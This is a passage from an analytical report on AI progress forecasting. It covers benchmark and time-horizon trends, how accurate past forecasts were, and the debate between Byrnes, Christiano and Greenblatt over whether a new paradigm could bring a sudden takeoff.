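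These estimates include the benefit of thinking for longer. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much per question, which accounted for roughly half of its gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and Berg also had to guess which models shared a base, and improvements in ordinary pre-training could have distorted their curve. They consider the estimates highly uncertain but strong evidence of a very large improvement on some tests.

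The gain was broad but uneven. Scores improved on about 90 per cent of the benchmarks that Epoch AI could check. The largest gains were in mathematics and programming, while reasoning models were hardly better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Reasoning training works best on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and most benchmarks are made up of such tasks. The share of real work that improved could therefore be smaller than the share of benchmarks.

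### What the trends did next

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. This is the 90 per cent acceleration mentioned earlier. The rise was uneven, as a selection of the record-setting models shows.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 |
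| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |

The record rose by 1.5 points in the 13 months after GPT-4 and then by 15 points in the next eight months. In April 2024, a forecaster extending the old rate of 8 points a year would have predicted a score of about 140 for November 2025. The actual score was 154, and the 14-point difference equals about 1.7 years of progress at the old rate.

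The acceleration began five months before the first reasoning model, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation unless the estimated date is wrong. The date could well be off by a few months, because the scores of early models have margins of error of many points, and Epoch AI advises particular caution with those from before 2023.

Progress in models without reasoning did not speed up. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. This suggests that the rate of progress depends on the method. However, laboratories had by then moved much of their effort to reasoning models, which would have slowed progress in the older kind anyway.

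Growth in time horizons sped up too, but the size of the change depends on where the comparison starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the full series since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. The forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* also lists 131 days since 2023.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
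|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 13× |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 48× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 295× |

All three rates come from the same dataset, yet over two years the highest gives more than 20 times the growth of the lowest. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for a general audience, advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than its latest point. This is sensible if they remember that the slope depends heavily on the starting year. Epoch AI dates the change to October 2024 and finds an acceleration of only 40 per cent, whereas a fall in doubling time from 196 days to 89 is an acceleration of 120 per cent.

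The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131, although the models were largely the same. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered some recent values by up to a fifth but barely changed the longer-run rates. Poleg, who tracks METR's published results, gives later doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

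So far, the faster rate has given the more accurate forecast. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. By April 2026, the record would have risen to 8 to 9 hours if it doubled every 196 days, or to about 15 hours if it doubled every 89 days. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, announced that month, at 16 hours or more.

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR calculates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures and finding the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, that length lies beyond nearly all the data, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. Until METR has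 enough longer tasks, we can't tell from the series whether the fast trend has continued, sped up or ended.

### One trend or several

The acceleration could mean that each method has its own speed, or that progress has been speeding up all along. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to the early part of the record on each of four measures, then tested how well each curve predicted the following six months. The measures were the capabilities index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks.

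On the first three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with time horizons on a logarithmic scale. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that bend steadily upwards did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data can't rule out continuous acceleration. The choice makes a big difference to a forecast, because with two straight lines progress stays at the new rate until something else changes, while a steadily bending curve keeps getting steeper.

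Scores on the WeirdML benchmark showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for such conditions. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might miss a real acceleration. Still, the result supports the suspicion that progress sped up mainly where developers could reward correct answers automatically.

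The agreement between the capabilities index and time horizons is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a flaw common to both could produce the same acceleration in each. Both rely heavily on mathematics and programming, and people design new benchmarks with current models in mind. Epoch AI moved its index to a new statistical model in November 2026, so comparisons with older scores need some care.

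A temporary burst of progress would look much the same so far. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post about the January update, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable part of compute spending. Toby Ord similarly argues that developers could increase such training cheaply only while it was a tiny part of the budget. Growth in the capabilities index had not slowed by September 2026.

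In these three cases, extrapolating the old trend gave errors of a few years. AlexNet was three to six years ahead of the trend in image recognition, and AI models in late 2025 were nearly two years ahead of the old trend on the capabilities index. Yamashita's forecast for Go was a year too early. These errors are modest compared with the gaps between AGI forecasts, which are often decades. But the error kept growing wherever the new method also improved faster than the old one.

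These cases are a biased sample, because people remember 2012, 2016 and 2024 for new methods that worked. Methods that failed to beat the old ones don't appear in the record, and long plateaus are less memorable. The year after GPT-4, when the best score hardly moved, should count as much as the year that followed it. It seems fair to conclude that new methods have sometimes sped up progress, but not that forecasters should always assume the next one will.

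### How past forecasts did

For her 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra had to estimate how fast better algorithms would reduce the compute required for transformative AI, roughly AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She started from the 16-month halving time in Hernandez and Brown and the older record in Grace's 2013 report. She then lengthened the halving time to two to three years, an improvement of about 1.3× to 1.4× a year, partly because a general system might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged that this left a lot of room for judgement.

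Cotra's rate is very low compared with later estimates for language models. Over the six years from 2020, it gives a gain of 4× to 8×, whereas 3× a year gives 729×. But her rate is close to Steven Byrnes's estimate of 30 per cent a year for the core learning algorithm, and to the 1.24× a year found in an experiment on model recipes at small scale. Cotra seems to have underestimated how fast developers would get more out of a given amount of compute by all methods combined, but she may have been nearly right about the part that comes from better learning algorithms alone.

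*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a forum post, made the same kind of error. It predicted that algorithms would improve 100 to 1,000 times between 2020 and 2030, or 1.6× to 2× a year. It also predicted that budgets would grow 1,000 to 10,000 times and hardware would improve 8 to 13 times, which together imply that training compute would grow 2.5× to 3.2× a year. The compute used for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year. The post predicted very fast progress by the standards of the time, but its forecasts for both algorithms and compute were too low.

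Experts who gave their own judgement also tended to guess low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on other questions) how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it an 8.6 per cent chance, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said benchmark results again suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

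Not all forecasts underestimated progress. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. When its authors checked their predictions for 2025, measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A later assessment put it nearer 75 per cent. If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an event placed two years after publication would happen after 3.1 years; at 75 per cent, it would happen after 2.7. But the scenario assumes that progress speeds up, so a small early shortfall could become a longer delay.

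Soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected the first "weakly general" AI around 2026. In July 2026, they expected it in August 2028. The earlier forecast was too optimistic, but the expected wait still shrank from about three years to two.

### Why some forecasts were too slow and others too fast

These results can all be true, partly because the forecasters started from different expectations. Progress can be much faster than cautious experts expect and still much slower than in a scenario where AI soon automates research. Suppose one forecaster in early 2024 expected the capabilities index to keep rising by 8 points a year, and another expected 23. With an actual rate of 15, the first would have predicted about half of it, and the second would have seen progress at 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

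The forecasts also concern different things. A benchmark question is about one score, usually on a test that developers are trying to beat. The Metaculus question requires a single system to do well on a school mathematics exam, resolve ambiguous sentences, pass a form of the Turing test and learn an old video game from a limited amount of play. Language models passed human level on the exam long ago, but the date depends on the slowest item, so faster progress in mathematics doesn't bring it forward if nobody is working on the video game.

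AGI is more like the Metaculus question than a benchmark because it too depends on the slowest items. These may include work that is hard to check automatically and has not sped up since 2024. A forecaster who corrects for the experts' mistake by simply raising the expected rate of progress may therefore predict the next test score more accurately but the date of AGI less accurately.

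## Whether progress in language models predicts progress under a new method

Language models may never be able to do some of the work that AGI requires, however long they keep improving. Some researchers therefore think the recent pace says little about AGI. Their argument has three steps:

1. AGI may need a different paradigm from large language models.
2. The measured pace belongs to language models and to the compute, data and staff that went into them.
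3. The measured pace therefore does not determine how fast the successor will improve.

This doesn't mean that AGI is far away. A forecaster who accepts the argument has to estimate two unknowns instead of one: how long researchers will take to find the new method, and how fast it will then improve. The search could take decades, and the improvement could take anything from weeks to many years.

The second step is only partly true. A new method can use the same chips, data centres and researchers, so growth in these inputs could continue, but efficiency gains may not carry over. For example, a better way to balance model size and training data is no help to a system that does not learn from a fixed body of text.

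### What language models may lack

Critics tend to name the same few missing abilities, including learning from a small number of examples. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, first learned by imitating 971,000 games between people. At ten minutes a game, that is 18.5 years of non-stop play. It then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the level of the best human players. That is at least a thousand times more than any professional could play in a lifetime. Language models likewise learn from far more text than anyone could read.

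Another is learning on the job. Developers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it, so the model can take notes but does not build up skill as an employee does. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader suggested that this explains why models do worse on long tasks. People who fail at a step often keep trying until they can do it nearly every time, whereas a model keeps making errors at about the same rate.

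Small error rates matter a great deal in long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes only 37 per cent of the tasks. At 99.9 per cent, it finishes 90 per cent. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if language models disappointed economically, he would guess that poor reliability was the reason. He did not expect them to disappoint, but he compared them to his self-driving car, which looked as if it could do everything and still had a long way to go.

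Byrnes's test for AGI combines all of these abilities. The system would have to write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He believes that language models will never manage this, whatever developers add to them, but he does not argue for this in the post.

The critics disagree about how different the successor to language models has to be. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, though not a language model, while Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. LeCun's approach would keep more of today's tools and expertise than Marcus's.

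Other researchers expect more compute and many small changes to be enough, and recent results have helped their case. METR's time horizons have reached 16 hours or more, which makes it hard to believe some critics' earlier claim that language models had made no progress at all on planning or reliability. But those horizons cover only tasks that a program can score, and leading models fell short on Epoch AI's everyday work.

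Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that, if AI can fully automate AI research before 2035, there is about a 65 per cent chance that language models are the key paradigm, though he said he could imagine changing this to anything between 30 and 90 per cent. He gave about a 30 per cent chance that scaling up language models leads all the way to superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly everything. Another commenter argued that a new paradigm is probably necessary if language models have not automated AI research by 2030–2032, because growth in compute has to slow around 2030 and easily available text will be running out.

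### How long the search could take

Nobody can extrapolate progress towards a method that hasn't been thought of yet, because performance records begin only when a method works well enough to test. Someone could try to extrapolate from the problems that language models haven't solved, but the answer would depend on what they counted. Counting benchmark scores suggests that AGI is close, while counting solutions to learning from few examples might suggest that it is centuries away.

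Byrnes guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away and adds that nobody really knows. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* saw no good reason to expect a much better paradigm within 5 or 10 years if language models fall short. The commenter wrote that neuroscience is an old field and that researchers still haven't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. Another commenter replied that large enough training runs have only recently become affordable, so earlier failures may be weak evidence about the next ten years.

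Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tries to put numbers on the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last breakthrough of a given size came *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is:

*chance = t / (a + t)*

He wrote in 2026, nine years after the transformer appeared and sixteen years after what he considers the start of modern deep learning. He gives the first two columns of waiting times below, and the other two follow from the same formula.

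| Size of the next breakthrough | 25% chance within | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 81 years |
| As big as deep learning | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 144 years |

Alexander stresses that even someone who thinks AGI needs another idea as big as deep learning should give that idea a 25 per cent chance of arriving within about five years. But the same rule gives a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 48 years. He treats the rule's estimates of the wait as upper bounds, because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and AI will soon contribute more to research.

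The formula uses only the date of the last breakthrough, so it doesn't account for how hard the next one is. It also predicts when a breakthrough of a certain size will come, not whether it will lead to AGI. The wait for AGI would be longer if it needed two such breakthroughs, or if the next one solved some other problem. The table is therefore a good reason not to assume a long wait, but it only weakly supports any particular date.

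Once someone finds a new method, today's infrastructure should make it quicker to use. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, and Alexander thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up. A lab that found a successor to the transformer in 2030 would already have enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

AI systems might also find the new method themselves. Progress in language models would then help predict when the method will arrive, even if it didn't predict how fast the method will improve. Byrnes doubts that AI systems will find it. He expects language models to help researchers as search engines and programming tools already do, but not to do the research on their own.

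### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Byrnes thinks the successor will learn roughly as the brain does and could become superintelligent within two years of showing promise. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he considers a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without any change to the brain's design.

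He infers from this that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet. He thinks language models lack it and make up for it with huge amounts of compute and engineering. Developers now build training material for one skill after another, whereas a person who wants to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot just practises for a few hours. A brain-like AGI would learn new jobs the same way, so nobody would have to adapt it to each one.

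The differences from language models in *Foom & Doom 1* are extreme:

| | Brain-like AGI, by Byrnes's guess | Language models, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware needed to train to human level | About one gaming graphics chip | Data centres |
| Training compute | 1,000 times less than language models used in 2022 | About 5× more each year since 2020 |
| Research needed to go from first impressive results to superintelligence | 0–30 person-years | Millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario |
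| Time that would take | 0–2 years | Several months in *AI 2027*, with AI doing the research |

The low figure for research comes partly from how the system would learn. Language models get most of their ability from imitating human writing, which quickly gives them useful skills but makes it hard to go far beyond what people know. Byrnes compares a brain-like system to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which started with only the rules and had to discover everything else. Such a program takes a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled person, but little more to go well past it.

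Deaf children in Nicaragua who had not grown up with a grammatical language created one of their own. A language model trained on data with no grammatical language would not create one.

The new method would also attract little attention at first, because it wouldn't seem impressive until it did something that language models can't already do. Byrnes thinks that anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would have stopped it before that point. A single training run might even take it from unimpressive to superintelligent.

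This would be a fast takeoff, the usual name for a very rapid rise from modest AI to superintelligence, but it would not depend on AI improving itself. Byrnes uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

*speed of improvement = effort spent on improvement / difficulty of improvement*

Forecasters who expect language models to lead to a fast takeoff usually think that improvement will be difficult but that millions of AI researchers will supply enough effort. Byrnes thinks improvement will be easy once the method changes, so a small team would be enough.

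Byrnes's argument relies heavily on the brain, which proves that a very capable learning algorithm exists and can run on little power. The brain doesn't show that the algorithm is simple enough for people to find, or that an early copy would run efficiently on a graphics chip. Byrnes bases his compute estimate on his own views about what the brain computes, and he says nobody knows how the cortex works.

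### How quickly researchers exhaust a method

To support the idea that little research would be needed, Byrnes draws on a dispute older than language models. The dispute is over how much more efficient people can make a method once it works, with the same data and hardware, and how long that takes.

One answer, which Byrnes associates with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that researchers get close to the limit very quickly. In 2018 Christiano imagined giving smart graduate students from 1990 the data, hardware and software tools of 2017, but none of the AI research. He thought it plausible that 20 of them could nearly reach the 2017 state of the art in three years, or 60 person-years of work.

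The other answer is that very many small improvements to a method are possible. Together they make it many times more efficient, but finding them takes thousands of person-years.

If the first answer is right, a new method won't stay inefficient for long. A small team could take it from its first success to nearly its full potential, perhaps before others noticed. If the second is right, early versions would be expensive and clumsy for years, and competitors would have time to see that better ones were coming.

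In his February 2026 essay on algorithmic progress, Byrnes argues that the history of language models supports the first answer. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm after the transformer have contributed only about 10× since 2018. To him, this suggests that few improvements were left to find once the transformer existed, and that the same would be true of its successor. A forecaster who expects AGI to come from language models would instead take the low rate as a reason to expect AGI later.

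He calls this weak evidence. It is an analogy from one technology to another, his efficiency estimate might be wrong, and he had not checked whether other fields show the same pattern. Image recognition seems to fit less well, since later systems that were also deep neural networks achieved a 44-fold gain over AlexNet. Even a 10× gain in language models partly supports the second answer if it took thousands of researchers.

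In July 2026 Byrnes added that if language models did improve through a long series of advances, it was because they rely on data and compute in a way that a brain-like system would not. He may be right, but this makes it hard for the history of language models to count against him. He could explain a long series of improvements as a special case, while a finding of only a few would support a sudden jump.

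Christiano expects a more gradual takeoff. He agrees with Byrnes that people quickly get the most out of a method, but Byrnes makes an exception for new paradigms, which may be very hard to discover. Without that exception, a vastly better method is unlikely to stay undiscovered for long in a field where so many people are looking.

### Why a worse version might come first

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expected that someone would build a slightly worse AGI first, and that it would already transform the economy. The world would then have been changing quickly for years by the time superintelligence arrived.

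Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. Bostrom used "slow" differently, as AI Impacts explains, for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, and called one lasting months or years "moderate". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

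The other argument for gradual progress is that when a technology could earn huge profits, companies compete to make every small improvement, leaving few large ones for a newcomer to find. Byrnes concedes that it is rare for anyone to suddenly develop a very profitable capability that others could have developed years earlier. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also notes that mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and that the proof might still turn out to be simple.

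Greenblatt counts the enormous investment in AI as evidence for gradual progress, since people who expected a sudden jump had not predicted that investment. He considers it about twice as likely if progress is gradual as if there is a sudden jump. That would lower a 50 per cent belief in a sudden jump to 33 per cent, and a 90 per cent belief to 82 per cent.

But most of this money goes into language models. According to Alexander, frontier laboratories won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while the current one keeps improving with scale. If investment makes progress smooth, a neglected alternative could still improve in a sudden jump. Byrnes's brain-like method has received some attention, since he says researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. But few of them were trying to build a commercial product.

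Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long predicted a fast takeoff, accepts that most inventions have precursors but denies that those precursors must matter much. The Wright brothers' earlier machines did not fly 20 per cent as well as their first successful aeroplane. No cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth as many transactions.

Small changes can also have very large effects near a threshold. If each generation of neutrons in a nuclear reactor is 0.999 times as large as the one before, the reaction almost dies out after 10,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times as large, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold over the same period. Yudkowsky suspects that AI able to improve itself would behave similarly.

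Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what to learn from chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains are much like ours, but chimpanzees haven't got even part of the way to building a spaceship. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make every version of their AI useful. Yudkowsky answers that a fairly small change to a brain still produced a huge range of new abilities, so something similar must be possible in AI. His answer doesn't settle whether developers would reach such a change before less general systems had transformed the economy.

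### The pace through the human range

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt applied the gradual case to Byrnes's scenario. He doubts that a simple core would mean quick progress. Someone could explain most of how a modern language model works in about 30 pages, yet developers needed years of research to produce one.

He also expects the new method to work first on a very large computer. An early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as the brain to match the best human experts, though it would be better than them at some tasks. If existing data centres could supply that much, laboratories would have an impressive AI long before anyone could run one on a gaming chip. Greenblatt thinks that more than a year before superintelligence fits on such a chip, someone will use a big cluster to train a system that can automate much of AI research.

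Making the new method 1,000 times more efficient would take 6.3 years at 3× a year, a common estimate for language models, and 3 years at 10×. Doing it in 2 years would require about 32× a year. Byrnes could reply that researchers will make most of these gains while the method still seems unimportant, because they would rather spend a few months speeding up a training run than wait a year for it to finish.

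Another commenter suggested that progress might also be slowed by the number of discoveries needed. Evolution works through small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm may consist of, say, 20 separate innovations. Researchers who had found only some of them might have an AGI that was very expensive or only as capable as an unskilled worker, and they would need time to find the rest. But researchers copying a brain may find the parts in a different order than evolution did, and another reader pointed out that a copied steam engine may not run until the last part is in place. Byrnes thinks the system would not impress anyone until it was almost complete.

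How fast a method passes through the human range also depends on how much it improves with extra compute. Greenblatt measures ability in standard deviations of human performance. About two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, and a skilled person might be two above it. He roughly estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves language models by one standard deviation, while it improved AlphaZero at Go by perhaps two to four.

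The table shows how long a system would take to go from a skilled person's level to 7.5 standard deviations above the average, which is Greenblatt's example of strongly superhuman ability at Go. The times are based on effective compute growing 12× a year, as in the example at the start of the report.

| Gain from ten times the effective compute | Increase needed | Time at 12× a year |
|---|---|---|
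| 1 standard deviation (language models) | 316,000× | 5.1 years |
| 2 (low estimate for AlphaZero) | 562× | 2.5 years |
| 4 (high estimate for AlphaZero) | 24× | 1.3 years |
| 6 (fast case Greenblatt considers possible) | 8× | 10 months |

A new method could therefore pass through the human range several times faster than language models even if its effective compute grew no faster. Greenblatt's own best guess for AI that is about to overtake top experts is a gain of 1.2 standard deviations, which would take 4.2 years. These figures are rough, and Go is much narrower than AGI. AlphaZero's predecessors also took years to get from amateur to professional level.

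Greenblatt put the chance of something close to Byrnes's scenario at about 3 per cent. He defined this as a small team with fewer than 32 high-end AI chips taking a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He thought a smaller jump, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, had about a 10 per cent chance of happening before AI can fully automate AI research.

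### A new method built onto language models

A new method might not start from scratch, since developers could add it to an existing language model, for example by letting the model update its weights or build up a useful memory as it works. One of Byrnes's commenters expects AGI to come from a system like this before anyone builds a fully brain-like one. The commenter hopes that such systems will "learn badly before they learn well", which would give people some warning.

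Greenblatt thinks developers would combine a new brain-like method with existing language models because the combination would be useful sooner. A half-finished version of the method may be useless on its own but valuable as an addition to a model that already knows a great deal. Developers could also train the new system to imitate good human work on a huge scale (about 10²⁶ operations), even though people don't learn that way. It would then be useful earlier, and its progress would look more like a continuation of the existing trend.

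Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder learning. Someone trying to understand a puzzling remark asks what it means, and would learn less by automatically repeating it. He also doubts that developers could improve language models by adding parts of the brain's design, because they already use the parts they know to be helpful. They lack the cortex's algorithm, which he expects to replace the language model.

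Greenblatt replies that language models do more than repeat what they have read. Training on random computer code, for instance, makes them better at many other things. Nobody can test whether a brain-like method would benefit in the same way until someone develops such a method. But if imitation helps even a little, companies with large datasets and very large computers have a strong reason to use it.

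A combined system could still change the economy abruptly, even if its measured ability followed a smooth trend. As long as people have to check its work, the cost of checking limits how much it can save, even as it makes fewer mistakes every year. Once it is reliable enough to work unchecked, that cost disappears, and demand for human labour might drop suddenly.

Alexander predicts that a new paradigm will start where language models stop and then improve at the same rate. A combined system would fit the first part of this prediction, since it would keep what the language model had already learned. The second part is much less certain, because reasoning models were also built onto existing language models and have improved much faster than models without reasoning.
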